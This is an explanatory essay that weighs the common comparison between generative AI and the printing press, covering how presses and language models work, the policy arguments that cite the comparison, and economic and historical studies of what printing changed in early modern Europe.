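# Is AI like the printing press? How information technologies shape which ideas spread and who controls them

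## What the printing press comparison claims about AI

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, politicians, executives and scholars have often compared generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images, sound or video on request, to the printing press. Johannes Gutenberg began printing in Mainz, Germany, around 1450, and by 1500 presses were running across Europe. People who make the comparison usually mean that AI will change who knows things, who gets heard and who holds power on a similar scale, which some present as a promise and others as a warning. Few say which feature of the press they have in mind, even though a press and an AI model do rather different jobs.

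### How a press and a language model work

Gutenberg printed with movable type, meaning reusable metal letters. In the method that became standard, a craftsman carved each letter on the end of a steel punch, hammered the punch into a piece of copper to leave a hollow, fitted the copper into a small mould and poured in a molten alloy of lead, tin and antimony. Each pour made one copy of the letter, and the shop could cast as many copies as it needed. A compositor then picked letters from a case, lined them up into words and pages, and locked the pages into a frame. One worker dabbed ink on the raised letters. Another laid a sheet of paper over them and pulled a bar that pressed a flat plate down onto the sheet. They repeated this a few hundred times, then took the type apart and used it for the next pages.

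An edition is all the copies of a book printed from one setting of type. The copies were nearly identical, but printers sometimes stopped partway through to correct a mistake and kept the sheets they had already printed.

A press made money only when many people wanted the same text and the printer could reach them, because the printer had to pay nearly all the costs, including type, wages and expensive paper, before selling any copies. Ada Palmer, a historian of the Renaissance at the University of Chicago, gives Gutenberg as an example in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*. She says he could make 300 copies of a book for the cost of one, but few people in his small town wanted a Bible or were allowed to read one, so he sold seven and went bankrupt. Her figures are approximate (the real edition was probably nearer 180),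 but a creditor did take over the press.

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Its developers first split the text into tokens, fragments that are often shorter than a word. During training, the model reads a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the passage is "Gutenberg lived in" and the next token is "Mainz", a probability of 0.2 for "Mainz" gives a penalty of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, in the direction that reduces the penalty. Engineers repeat this process, called gradient descent, over an enormous number of passages. To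 write, the model starts with a user's request, picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text.

That first round of training produces what engineers call a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes the whole business as a supply chain, and much of it comes after this point. The developer, or another firm, trains the model further on chosen material. People rate its answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rated well. A company's rules and preferences enter most directly at this later stage, called post-training. Even then, the model is what the paper calls an "inert artifact", usable only by experts with a lot of computing power until somebody builds a service around it. Most people therefore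 use a language model on a company's terms, typing into a box while the company's servers do the work. Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the files and anyone with suitable computers can run them without the developer's service.

### Cheap copies and cheap composition

The printing press made texts cheaper to copy, whereas a language model makes new texts easier to write. Before print, anyone who wanted another copy of a book had to pay a scribe to write it out. The press lowered the price of each additional copy but did little for the author, who still had to write the first one. With a language model, a tenant who needs a letter to a landlord can get a new one in seconds, and a different one by asking again. Copying that letter also costs almost nothing, but computers and the internet had already made copying cheap.

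Printers and AI companies both have to spend heavily in advance, but they recover the money differently. A printer sold copies of one text to hundreds of people, while an AI company recovers its training costs by supplying separate text to each user, and the largest services have millions of users.

Some who favour the comparison also see a difference between AI and print. *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, a Wall Street Journal article by former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, says that nothing since the invention of printing has so shaken up human thinking. It adds that AI reverses what print did, because the press caused a "profusion" of thought and AI achieves its "distillation and elaboration". On this view, AI's effect is comparable to print's in size but opposite in direction, which makes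 print an odd source of lessons about AI.

### Who makes the comparison, and for what

The comparison is older than chatbots. In *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998), James Dewar of RAND, an American research institute, made an unusually explicit version of it for the internet. Dewar described the press as the first true one-to-many medium and networked computers as the first true many-to-many medium, and saw no comparable event between them. That implies radio and television were variations on what print had already done. The paper then goes through parallels in how people store, update and look up knowledge. Dewar reasoned that the more parallels there are, the likelier the internet is to have effects as large as those of the press.

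Dewar concluded that the changes would be as dramatic as those in early modern Europe, that unintended consequences would dominate, that the full effects would take decades to see, and that governments should therefore keep the internet unregulated and treat policy as a series of experiments. Dewar called all this "speculation of the highest order". The comparison also relied heavily on one historian, Elizabeth Eisenstein, who had argued in 1979 that printing helped to cause the Reformation and the Scientific Revolution, and Dewar acknowledged that not every historian agreed. By the time Graham (2016) studied it in *The Printing Press as Metaphor*, the parallel between print and the digital age was common on book jackets and in conference talks.

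Language models do not fit neatly into either of Dewar's categories. A chatbot writes a private text for one reader at a time, but a handful of companies run chatbots that serve very large numbers of readers at once.

AI executives made the comparison early. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023, "We think it can be a printing press moment." CNN (2023) reported the remark together with his call for safeguards, and Hendrix's (2023) full *Transcript* shows that a few minutes later he suggested the government might license and test the most capable models before release. At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said AI might turn out like the printing press, which he credited with spreading knowledge and power to ordinary people, or like the atom bomb.

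Yann LeCun, the computer scientist who long led AI research at Meta, uses the same history to argue against restrictions on AI that anyone can download and modify. TechCentral.ie reported that at the VivaTech fair in Paris, LeCun compared limits on distributing AI models to a ban on the printing press, and said that generative AI makes people smarter just as print did. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* gives a more detailed version of the argument, in which the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisted print, but it still brought mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. In a speech at a United Nations event, transcribed in Belshaw (2026), *On the importance of Open Source AI*, LeCun called such restrictions "medieval obscurantism".

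Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wants more regulation than LeCun and draws his case for it from the same period. In Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024), Wheeler called AI the biggest thing since Gutenberg's press and said that both redistribute power. Other craftsmen could copy Gutenberg's design, much as developers can now copy and adapt open-source AI, so in Wheeler's view no authority could control the machine itself. Pope Leo X understood this in 1515 and forbade the publication of any book without the Church's approval. Wheeler found the ban clumsy but thought it aimed at the right target. He thought governments should watch what AI does rather than regulate the technology itself, starting with fraud, discrimination and the abuses that digital platforms already commit.

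People have used the printing press comparison to argue for leaving a new medium unregulated, licensing its most powerful versions, keeping it open to everyone, and policing its effects. Because the comparison fits all four policies, it cannot help much in choosing between them.

Palmer has both used and criticized the comparison. In *We are an information revolution species*, Palmer (2023) is hopeful about people gaining the power to make things. Students who now write an essay on a Shakespeare scene could direct three filmed versions of it, and the victim of an injustice could make a professional-looking documentary about it. Palmer also expects the technology to threaten livelihoods, as print threatened the scribes, and proposes safety nets and copyright reform as remedies. Three years later, in *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row*, an interview with Liu, Palmer and Erkers in the magazine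 *Asterisk*, Palmer said Silicon Valley likes the analogy because technologists enjoy the thought that their product will speed up history. Ken Liu, a novelist, also heard some self-justification in it, since people who call a change inevitable don't have to take responsibility for it.

Palmer also thinks that personal computers, the internet, mobile phones, social media and generative AI are stages of a single computer revolution, and that people are wrong to count them as separate revolutions. Pamphlets and newspapers were likewise later stages of the print revolution. If that is right, ChatGPT corresponds to something like the pamphlet, and the early computer corresponds to Gutenberg's workshop.

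Others object to the comparison's account of print history. Drimmer's *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* (2025), an essay by a book historian, treats its title phrase as a slogan that promoters of AI have adopted. New Savanna's *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023) quotes at length the economist Tyler Cowen, who credited the press with enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions and counted the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao among its harms. The post replies that a press spreads thought and cannot create it. That objection weakens the claim about print, but it is less clear how much it weakens claims about AI, which composes text as well as spreading it.

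### Five separate claims

Anyone who says that AI is like the printing press may be saying any of the following.

1. More people will be able to publish.
2. Texts will become more reliable, and easier to check and trace.
3. Control over what people can say and read will shift.
4. Different ideas will spread.
5. AI is the same kind of thing as a press.

These claims need separate evidence, because each could be true while the others are false. For instance, more people might publish while control becomes more concentrated, if everyone writes with AI from the same three companies.

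The printing press comparison often combines a claim about publishing with one about reading. LeCun's version moves from everyone being able to read the Bible to everyone being able to spread knowledge, as if these were one change. But someone who bought a printed Bible in 1500 still had no press to publish with. A person with a chatbot can produce pages of fluent prose and post them online, but may not find any readers. Evaluating the comparison requires identifying which of these abilities was scarce before and which one the new technology supplies.

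Dewar's version of the comparison focuses mainly on reliability. Readers across Europe had the same page, could write to the publisher about an error, and could expect a better second edition. That depends on fixity, meaning that a text stays the same across copies and over time, and on provenance, meaning that a claim can be traced to who said it, where and when. Two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get differently worded answers, and neither answer necessarily has an author or an earlier edition. People who compare AI with print seldom mention this part of print's history, although historians have written a great deal about it.

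On control, Wheeler remarks that both technologies redistribute power, without specifying who gains or loses it. A gatekeeper is a person, firm or authority that can decide what reaches an audience. Print weakened some gatekeepers but also gave popes and kings something new to regulate. With AI, the possible gatekeepers include governments, the companies that run the models, and whoever writes the rules for post-training.

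Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's terms "profusion" and "distillation" belong to the claim about which ideas spread. Printers chose texts that would sell, while a language model tends to produce whatever its training has made probable, and post-training then changes those probabilities.

The other claims depend on the last one, about what kind of technology AI is. Dewar's argument works only if the internet resembles the press in the respects that made the press matter, and the same goes for AI. Some scholars class AI with writing and print as a cultural technology, a tool that changes how people pass on and use what others know. Others think a system that can plan and act is a different kind of thing. If so, evidence from the fifteenth century is less relevant to all the other claims.

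### Site, logic and mechanism

In *AI is (not) the new* (2026), Google researchers Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton offer a way to make such comparisons precise. They call the usual kind "gestalt analogies", broad likenesses that convey how big a change is without specifying which property the comparison depends on. They warn that a government that focuses on the wrong property will write rules for a problem the new technology does not have.

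Their remedy is to describe a technology by its site, the human activity it acts on; its governing logic, the principle by which it organises material there; and its technical mechanism, the physical or computational process that carries out that principle. The site matters because the same technology can have different effects in different activities. The telegraph made news travel faster and favoured short factual dispatches, while in commodity markets it helped to create modern financial speculation. Logic and mechanism need separating because different mechanisms can carry out the same principle. A book's index, a library card catalogue and a search engine all point a reader to a source, by quite different means.

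Qadri and colleagues then work through two sites where AI is displacing something older.

| Site | Older technology and its logic | Language model's logic | Language model's mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Index, catalogue or search engine: points to a source | Infers a probable answer | Predicts tokens from patterns blended across the training text |
| Summing up a field | Encyclopedia: named editors judge what matters | Statistical consensus: what is common in the data surfaces | Compresses the training text into weights, then adjusts them in post-training |

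They next divide consequences into two sorts. Structural consequences follow from the mechanism, so the technology cannot work without making them possible. Contingent consequences depend on institutions and on choices that people could have made differently. They count the press's ability to turn out thousands of identical texts as structural, because that is what printing from set type does. They count the split in the Catholic Church as contingent, because it needed translations of the Bible into everyday languages and local princes willing to protect the reformers. Without those princes, sixteenth-century Europe might have had presses and still kept one Church.

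The distinction changes what one can infer from print to AI. LeCun's history of literacy, Enlightenment and the end of feudalism is mostly a list of contingent consequences, and so is Cowen's darker list. The press alone did not produce these consequences, so a resemblance to the press would not be enough for AI to produce them. A structural consequence would carry over only if the two mechanisms matched, and they do not, because printing repeats a text while a language model generates a new one.

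Qadri and colleagues treat the loss of provenance in AI as structural. A model has to blend its sources before it can write anything, so links that a developer adds afterwards point to documents the answer has already been separated from. They allow that retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents first and then writes from them, loses only some of the provenance. This weakens their claim somewhat, because it means that design can reduce the loss. By the same test, most people's reliance on a company's service to reach a model looks contingent, since open-weight models already run without one.

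Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the line is open to dispute. Their example is the difficulty of seeing why a model gives a particular answer. This difficulty may come from compressing so much text into billions of numbers. It may also come from AI companies' decisions not to publish their training data and not to spend more on research into how models work inside.

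## What printing changed in Europe, and how far the press was the cause

Qadri and colleagues sort the consequences of print into structural and contingent ones by reasoning about how a press works. Economists and sociologists have studied the same problem with data. Printers reached some European cities decades before others, so researchers can estimate the effect of the press by comparing cities that had one early with cities that did not.

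Nobody disputes that the press increased the number of books. Fourie, in *What is an Incunabulum?*, puts the output at about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years and almost 200 million in the century after that. (An incunabulum is a book printed before 1501.) Some other estimates for the first fifty years are nearer eight million. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, reports that the real price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, then fairly modestly over the next three centuries. The effects of all these books on the places that printed them are much harder to establish.

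### Did cities with a press grow faster?

Dittmar, an economist, looked for an answer in city populations because hardly any income records survive for individual cities in this period, and economic historians generally treat city growth as a sign of prosperity. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who came mainly for wages and trade.

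The population figures come from a reference work covering every European city that had at least 5,000 inhabitants at some point between 1000 and 1800, with estimates for every hundred years until 1700. Dittmar combined them with his own list of 205 cities that got a press between 1450 and 1500, compiled from the British Library's catalogue of early printed books and two histories of printing. His simplest comparison for 1500 to 1600 includes 454 cities, 135 of which had an early press.

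Dittmar measured growth as the natural logarithm of a city's population in 1600 divided by its population in 1500, so a city that grew from 10,000 people to 13,000 scores 0.26. The average, weighted by city size, was 0.27 for cities with an early press and 0.07 for the others. The gap varied widely by country. In England it was 0.95, but only two English cities in the comparison had an early press, and one of them was London. Germany and Italy together had 61 of the 135 press cities, and the gap was 0.04 in Germany and 0.02 in Italy. In the Netherlands, the press cities grew more slowly than the rest.

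Printers tended to settle in large cities, and large cities tended to grow slowly, so a simple comparison of cities with and without presses can mislead. Dittmar ran a regression that controlled for size, country, ports, navigable rivers, universities, capital status, Roman origins and the security of property. The estimated growth advantage for cities with presses was 0.19. For 1400 to 1500, when most of these cities had a press for little or none of the century, the same method gave 0.07, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

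He also followed 202 cities from 1300 to 1800 using difference-in-differences, which compares each city with its own record in other centuries and with other cities at the same time. The estimated advantage was 0.34 for 1500 to 1600. The estimates for the next two centuries were positive but too imprecise to rule out zero.

| Dittmar's comparison | Cities | Extra growth, 1500–1600 (log points) | As a percentage of city size |
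|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averages, weighted by size | 454 | 0.20 | about 22% |
| Regression with controls | 495 | 0.19 | about 21% |
| Same cities followed over time | 202 | 0.34 | about 40% |
| Distance from Mainz as instrument | 410 | 0.58 | about 78% |

Nearly all the advantage was in ports. Among ports the estimate for 1500 to 1600 was 1.39, which would mean that a port with a press ended the century about four times as large as it would have been without one. Among inland cities the estimate was 0.10 and not statistically significant. Dittmar attributes the difference to what merchants could learn from print. From the 1480s presses produced hundreds of arithmetic books and merchants' manuals that taught readers to convert currencies, work out interest and divide profits, and the first published account of double-entry bookkeeping appeared in 1494. These skills were most profitable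 where ships made long-distance trade cheap. The explanation is reasonable, but the port estimate depends on only 16 ports with an early press and 29 without. Most European cities were inland, and the evidence that a press sped up their growth is weak.

### Distance from Mainz as a test of cause

Printers may have picked towns that were already growing, though Dittmar has some historical evidence against this. Many early printers wandered from town to town until they found a backer, and ports, where he finds printing's effect on growth was largest, were less likely than other cities to get a press. For a stronger test, he used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through its effect on the cause.

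He uses a city's distance from Mainz as an instrument for whether it got an early press. Casting type required the right mixture of metals, and the method remained nearly a trade secret until a manual describing it came out in 1540. Most of the men who set up presses before 1500 were Germans who had trained with Gutenberg and his partners, or with one of their apprentices. They spread outward from Mainz, and those who built a profitable business had little reason to move on, so cities farther away were less likely to get an early press. If distance from Mainz affected later growth in no other way, any link between the two must come from the press.

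Among 410 cities, multiplying the distance from Mainz by about 2.7 (one unit in its logarithm) was associated with a fall of 0.06 in the chance of an early press and of about 0.03 in logarithmic growth over the next century. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.5, or 0.58 with unrounded figures. An early press would then have made a city about 1.8 times as large in 1600 as a similar city without one, which is Dittmar's 78 percentage points. The paper's abstract instead gives 60% faster growth for press cities, and Dittmar's summary on the economics site VoxEU also gives 60 points for this estimate. Both figures apparently come from reading 0.58 directly as a percentage.

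Some of Dittmar's checks support using distance from Mainz as an instrument. Cities near Mainz were not significantly larger in 1500 and were no more likely to have a university in 1450. Among German-speaking cities that still had no press in 1517, those closer to Mainz were no more likely to get one by 1600, as one would expect once printing was no longer a secret.

His evidence on growth before printing is weaker than it first appears. Dittmar reports no significant link between distance from Mainz and growth from 1400 to 1500. But the estimated link for those years, −0.05, is larger than the −0.03 he found for 1500 to 1600. It fails the test of significance because it is much less precise, so cities near Mainz may already have been growing faster. (An earlier version of the paper, which compared cities within the same country, pointed the other way, also without significance.)

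Mainz also stands on the Rhine, between the rich cities of northern Italy and those of the Low Countries, so being close to it could have helped a city's trade even without printing. Dittmar controls for rivers, ports, latitude and longitude, which reduces some of this concern. He also repeated the calculation using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg instead of Mainz, and none gave a significant result. However, several of these estimates were extremely large or negative, which usually happens when a distance barely predicts which cities got a press. The results confirm that printing spread from Mainz, but they do not rule out that closeness to Mainz helped cities in other ways.

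*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) used the same instrument, distance from Mainz, on different cities. Among cities in regions where some places turned Protestant and others did not, it found no link between distance from Mainz and growth in the sixteenth century. This suggests that Dittmar's growth result depends on which parts of Europe are in the sample, though it does not directly refute that result, because Rubin's cities and controls differ from Dittmar's.

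The estimate's size is another reason for caution. It implies that printing accounted for 68% of European city growth in the sixteenth century, when ocean trade was also transforming ports such as Lisbon and Seville. Dittmar calls the magnitude remarkable and suggests that the ordinary regression understates the effect, because the presence of a press is a crude measure of how much a city read and wrote. He concedes that the higher figure could be too high if cities near Mainz happened to have the most to gain from printing. The regression's 21%, which implies that printing accounted for 18% of city growth, is easier to believe.

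### Was printing too small to matter?

Economists who study whole countries have found no sign that the press affected productivity or income per person. Gregory Clark, an economic historian, argued that its effect on the whole economy was too small to measure because printing was a tiny industry. If books took up half a percent of all spending, for example, a two-thirds fall in their price would save buyers only about a third of one percent of their income.

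Dittmar replies that this counts only what book buyers saved and leaves out what they did with the books. A merchant who learns bookkeeping from a manual may gain far more than the manual cost, and so may the merchant's partners and customers. Dittmar compares the missing evidence to the case of computers, whose effect economists could not find in productivity figures before the mid-1990s. Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo also think printing mattered mainly for the ideas it spread, and they answer Clark in much the same way in their preprint, *How the medium shapes the message*.

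The reply leaves one problem with Dittmar's data unresolved. Cities grew by attracting migrants, so a press could have enlarged one city by drawing people who would otherwise have gone to another. Cities with presses would then show a large advantage over the others even if Europe as a whole gained nothing, and Clark and Dittmar could both be right. Dittmar's figures of 18% and 68% assume that presses did not slow the growth of cities without them. He offers evidence for that assumption in an appendix, but comparing cities cannot by itself show how much richer the continent became.

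### Printing and the Reformation

From 1500 to 1800, German cities with an early press grew more slowly than other German cities. Dittmar connects this with the Thirty Years War (1618–48), a largely religious conflict that emptied many prosperous German towns. He treats the war as related to printing, since print had helped to spread the Reformation and so the divisions behind the war. The war may therefore have partly cancelled any economic benefit of the press.

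Rubin tried to measure how much the press contributed to the Reformation by estimating how much more likely a city was to be Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600 if it had at least one press by 1500. His data cover Central and Western Europe, though most of the variation in religion comes from the Holy Roman Empire, a group of mainly German states under an elected emperor.

His explanation is mostly about supply. Martin Luther began his public attack on Church practices in 1517, and over the next three years 30 of his publications sold more than 300,000 copies. Reformers favoured pamphlets of about eight pages, which were cheap, easy to hide and suitable for reading aloud to people who could not read. Moving books by land was expensive and nobody held copyright, so pamphlets usually spread when printers in other towns reprinted them. People in or near a town with a press were therefore more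 likely to come across them.

The raw figures do not fit this account, since European cities with an early press were slightly less likely to turn Protestant than cities without one, although the difference could be chance. Press cities were larger and often had a bishop, and the Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers. Rubin controlled for city size and the presence of a bishop, along with trade links, self-government and distance from Wittenberg, where Luther taught, and from Zurich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform. After these adjustments, a city with an early press was about 9 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11 points more likely in 1600. Rubin found no significant effect for 1530, which is odd because pamphlets should have mattered most at the start.

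With distance from Mainz as the instrument, the figures are far larger, at 52 points in 1530, 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. In the journal version, Rubin (2014) gives the effect by 1600 as at least 29 points. He thinks the ordinary comparison hides the early effect because cities with many clergy and high literacy attracted printers and also resisted reform. That is plausible, but the whole estimate for 1530 then rests on the instrument. Another estimation method, reported in a footnote, gives weaker results and a slightly negative, statistically insignificant figure for 1600. The instrument is also weaker among German-speaking cities alone, though the results there are broadly similar.

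The declining figures suggest that print helped the Reformation arrive, but that other forces, especially politics, decided whether it lasted. Cologne was among the most productive printing cities in the German-speaking lands and remained Catholic, while Strasbourg and Nuremberg, which also printed heavily, accepted reform. In many towns the council appointed reforming preachers or kept them out. Rubin's evidence that a press made a city more likely to become Protestant, but did not guarantee it, fits fairly well with Qadri and colleagues' view that the split in the Church was a contingent consequence of print.

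The Reformation also changed what printers produced. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023), in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, found a sharp rise after 1517 in religious printing in everyday language instead of Latin. The rise was strongest in Protestant cities but also appeared in Catholic ones, and a similar change followed in non-religious books. Rubin counts only presses that existed before 1500, because pamphlets from the 1520s could be an effect of the Reformation rather than a cause of it.

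### A manual for witch-hunters

Printers also spread ideas that got people killed. Between 1450 and 1750 European authorities prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half. Belief in witches was much older, but in the fifteenth century theologians and inquisitors developed a new theory that witches had made pacts with the Devil and were conspiring against Christian society. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar, published the theory in a handbook, the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("The Hammer of Evil-Doers"), which explained how to investigate, interrogate and convict suspects. Kramer wanted town magistrates to hold these trials, and told them they could use torture and hearsay. Printers in nine cities had issued 28 editions by 1650.

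To see whether the handbook helped to spread the trials, sociologists followed 553 cities and larger towns in and around the Holy Roman Empire from 1400 to 1650, about a quarter of which held at least one trial. They estimated the odds that a city would hold its first witch trial in a given year, based on how many editions had appeared in the previous ten years, how many people other cities had tried and how near those cities were, and how central the city was in the trade network. They also accounted for religious battles, the weather and local government. When the number of recent editions rose by one standard deviation, from its average of about 1.1 to 2.8, the odds of a first trial rose by about 30%. Trials in nearby cities and strong trade ties to other well-connected cities also raised the odds.

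The link between the book and the trials is the weakest part of this evidence. The number of recent editions in a given year is the same for every city, so it can explain why trials became more common in some periods but not why some cities held them and others did not. Other things changed over the same periods, including the Empire's law code, which made harmful witchcraft a capital crime in 1532. Distance is a better test, since cities near a place of publication should have encountered the book sooner. The researchers found no such pattern. They point out that books are easy to transport, and that nobody knows how many copies of each edition were printed or where they went.

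There is fair evidence that printers were not only meeting local demand. Of the nine cities that printed Kramer's handbook, only five held witch trials, and three of those held none after 1489. Overall, the data support imitation between neighbouring authorities more strongly than reading as the reason trials spread, although the two probably worked together. Kramer's book gave magistrates a theory and a procedure, and a trial in the next town showed them that respectable people were using both.

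### Who became famous after printing

Jara-Figueroa and colleagues looked for print's effect on the kinds of people later generations remember. They collected nearly 40,000 biographies that appear in at least 15 language editions of Wikipedia and used machine learning to assign each person an occupation. They then counted the memorable people born in each period per billion people alive. This rate was flat for about 1,500 years and rose by more than half around the time of Gutenberg. The rate for political and religious figures had no such jump, so the increase came from other occupations, chiefly painters, composers and scientists.

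Jara-Figueroa and colleagues also compared cities, again using distance from Mainz as the instrument. Cities with a press by 1500 produced more scientists and artists who became famous, while the effect on political leaders was not significant. They conclude that each medium favours the people whose work it carries well. In their 2017 preprint, for example, the historical record after printing contains more composers, whose scores a printer could copy, but not more singers, whose performances nobody could record. Later, countries with more radios and televisions produced more performers and athletes who became famous, though the evidence for these media is only a correlation.

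The contrast between scientists and politicians is uncertain. In the preprint, which covers 5,335 cities, the estimated effect of an early press is 0.22 for scientists and 0.13 for political leaders, on a logarithmic scale, but the estimate for politicians is imprecise enough that the true effects could be the same. In the ordinary regression, without the instrument, an early press is associated with almost as large an increase in famous politicians as in famous artists. Part of the effect may also come from population growth. If Dittmar is right that press cities grew faster, they had more children who could become famous.

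The study's reliance on Wikipedia is a further problem, as Jara-Figueroa and colleagues acknowledge. Wikipedia's biographies reflect what its editors find worth recording, and those editors rely on sources that survived. A scientist whose work was printed in 1540 is easier to write about than one whose manuscripts were lost in 1340. Printing could therefore have raised the number of remembered scientists without raising the number of good ones. This doesn't refute the paper's claim, which is about historical records, but it limits what the finding can show about whether printing caused more science.

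The estimates for growth, religion and fame all indicate that the press mattered, but they all depend on the same assumption, that distance from Mainz affected a city only through printing, so they are not independent confirmations. Rubin also warns that if the press encouraged Protestantism, and Protestants learned to read in order to study the Bible, then some of the growth credited to printing may be due to the Reformation, and vice versa. Dittmar's result held up when he controlled for distance from Wittenberg. Rubin finds that encouraging, but he does not claim that his own data can separate the effects of printing and the Reformation.

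### China and Korea printed first

These studies cover only European cities. Rubin notes in passing that printing was known in the East for centuries before Gutenberg. Its history there offers a way to test any claim that the press alone transformed Europe.

Chinese printers were carving whole pages into wooden blocks by about the eighth century. The Diamond Sutra, a Buddhist text printed in 868, is the oldest surviving dated printed book. In the 1040s Bi Sheng, a Chinese craftsman, made movable type from baked clay. Korean monks printed a Buddhist book with metal type in 1377, roughly 75 years before Gutenberg's Bible, and in 1403 the Korean court set up a type foundry.

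None of this led to anything like the Reformation. In China, printed classics helped more men prepare for the civil service examinations, so print supported a state institution. The Korean court used much of its metal type to print fairly small runs of approved books for officials and scholars. Neither country had a single church with its own taxes and courts for pamphlet writers to attack, or hundreds of small territories whose rulers might shelter those writers.

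This shows that printing alone was not enough to cause what happened in Europe, or it would have produced the same result wherever it appeared. The press could still have been important in Europe, because a cause can have a large effect under some conditions and none under others. The city studies estimate what a press added under European conditions, and even there the effect varied, with a large gain for ports and little or none for inland cities.

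The East Asian comparison is also an imperfect test, because the technology differed. Chinese has thousands of characters, so a full set of type cost far more than a set for the Latin alphabet, and most Chinese printers kept to woodblocks. Someone who owned a set of blocks could print a few dozen copies, store the blocks and print more when customers asked. A European printer needed to reuse his type for the next pages, so he had to guess the demand and print hundreds of copies at once. That gave European printers a strong reason to seek distant buyers and to print works that sold quickly, such as short, angry pamphlets. Some of the difference between Europe and East Asia may therefore come from the different printing technologies.

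Unlike these presses, an AI model can be the same in every country. It could still strengthen an examination system in one and weaken a ruling party in another, depending on who runs it and what people there already want to argue about.

### How long the effects took

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Palmer said it took about forty years, until the 1490s, for printers to make money reliably. Pamphlets and printed news followed in the 1510s. A pamphlet could then get from Wittenberg to London in 17 days, a journey that had taken months a decade earlier. Palmer credits this speed with making the Reformation possible. Newspapers came later, and by her account print kept producing new upheavals for about 150 years.

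Many of the presses in the 205 cities that Dittmar counts by 1500 may have depended on patrons, which would explain how printing spread despite forty years of losses. Two professors at the Sorbonne, for example, started the first press in Paris as their own project, not as a business. Even so, 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities had no press in 1500. Palmer blames the delay on the lack of any network for selling books across Europe, and compares it with electronic books, which existed by the 1970s but had no real market until Amazon's Kindle appeared in 2007.

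The measured effects came decades after Gutenberg started printing. Luther's campaign began almost seventy years later. The growth advantage Dittmar found appears only between 1500 and 1600. He has one population figure per century, so his data can't show whether it began in 1510 or 1580. Kramer's handbook came out in 1487, but some of the largest German witch-hunts took place in the 1580s and the 1620s.

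AI has reached people much faster than print did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in October 2025 Sam Altman said that 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, were using it every week. Most of them already had a phone or a computer and an internet connection, so OpenAI did not face the delays that printers did in distributing books by ship and through book fairs.

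AI's larger consequences may come more slowly than its adoption. Weekly user counts show how many people have access to a chatbot, but print's large effects depended on what merchants, preachers and magistrates did with what they read, and institutions took decades to change. The comparison also depends on the starting date. If ChatGPT corresponds to the pamphlet, as Palmer's view implies, its three years should be compared with the pamphlet's spread, which was also very fast, and the slow decades came earlier, with the mainframe computers of the 1950s and 1960s. If AI is a new technology in its own right, the comparison starts in 2022, and most of its effects could lie well in the future.

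## Who can publish when producing text becomes cheap

Before a text reaches a reader, somebody has to write it, copy it, and get the copies to people who can and want to read them. The press made only copying cheaper, and a language model makes only writing cheaper, so whether either lets more people publish depends on what the other steps cost. Historians can answer this fairly well for early print, because some booksellers' accounts survive and buyers often wrote inside a book what they had paid for it.

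### How far book prices fell

The two-thirds fall that Dittmar reports for 1450 to 1500 works out at a little over 2% a year. In a later article for the LSE's business blog, Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, a data scientist, found that the decline lasted longer, with prices falling 2.4% a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or about 91% over a hundred years. Part of that came from changes in the books themselves. After allowing for differences in content, format, illustration and coloured ink, they put the decline at 1.7% a year, or about 82% over a century. Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change* (2019) uses the same research to show that the price of 200 pages fell from weeks of pay to much less than a day's. Dittmar's earlier paper had prices falling only modestly after 1500, but the later figures are probably the better guide because they come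 from price records that nobody had assembled before.

Averages don't show who could afford a book. Dondi (2020), in *From the Corpus Iuris to 'psalterioli da puti', on Parchment, Bound, Gilt*, studies this using the account book of Francesco de Madiis, a Venetian bookseller who sold about 25,000 printed books between May 1484 and January 1488. He priced them in soldi, and an ordinary builder in Venice earned about 15 soldi a day.

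| Book in de Madiis's shop | Price in soldi | Days of an ordinary builder's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Children's psalter | 1 to 4 | under a third |
| Donatus's Latin grammar, on paper | 5 | a third |
| Missal | 40 | just under 3 |
| Bible | 60 | 4 |
| Roman civil law with commentary, six volumes | 1,240 | 83 |

The shop's best-selling title was the children's psalter, which sold 659 copies. Children learned to read from this booklet of probably eight leaves, which contained the alphabet, the common prayers and a few psalms. Venetian printers must have printed thousands more, but only one copy from before 1488 survives, so the cheap end of the trade is easy to overlook. Dondi complains that economic historians have called early printed books a luxury for the few while citing hardly any prices as evidence.

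The ledger does not show that most books were cheap, either. About 70% of the sales came to 20 soldi or more, over a day's pay for a builder, though many of those sales included several books. Venice was Europe's largest producer of books, so prices there were probably lower than in most places.

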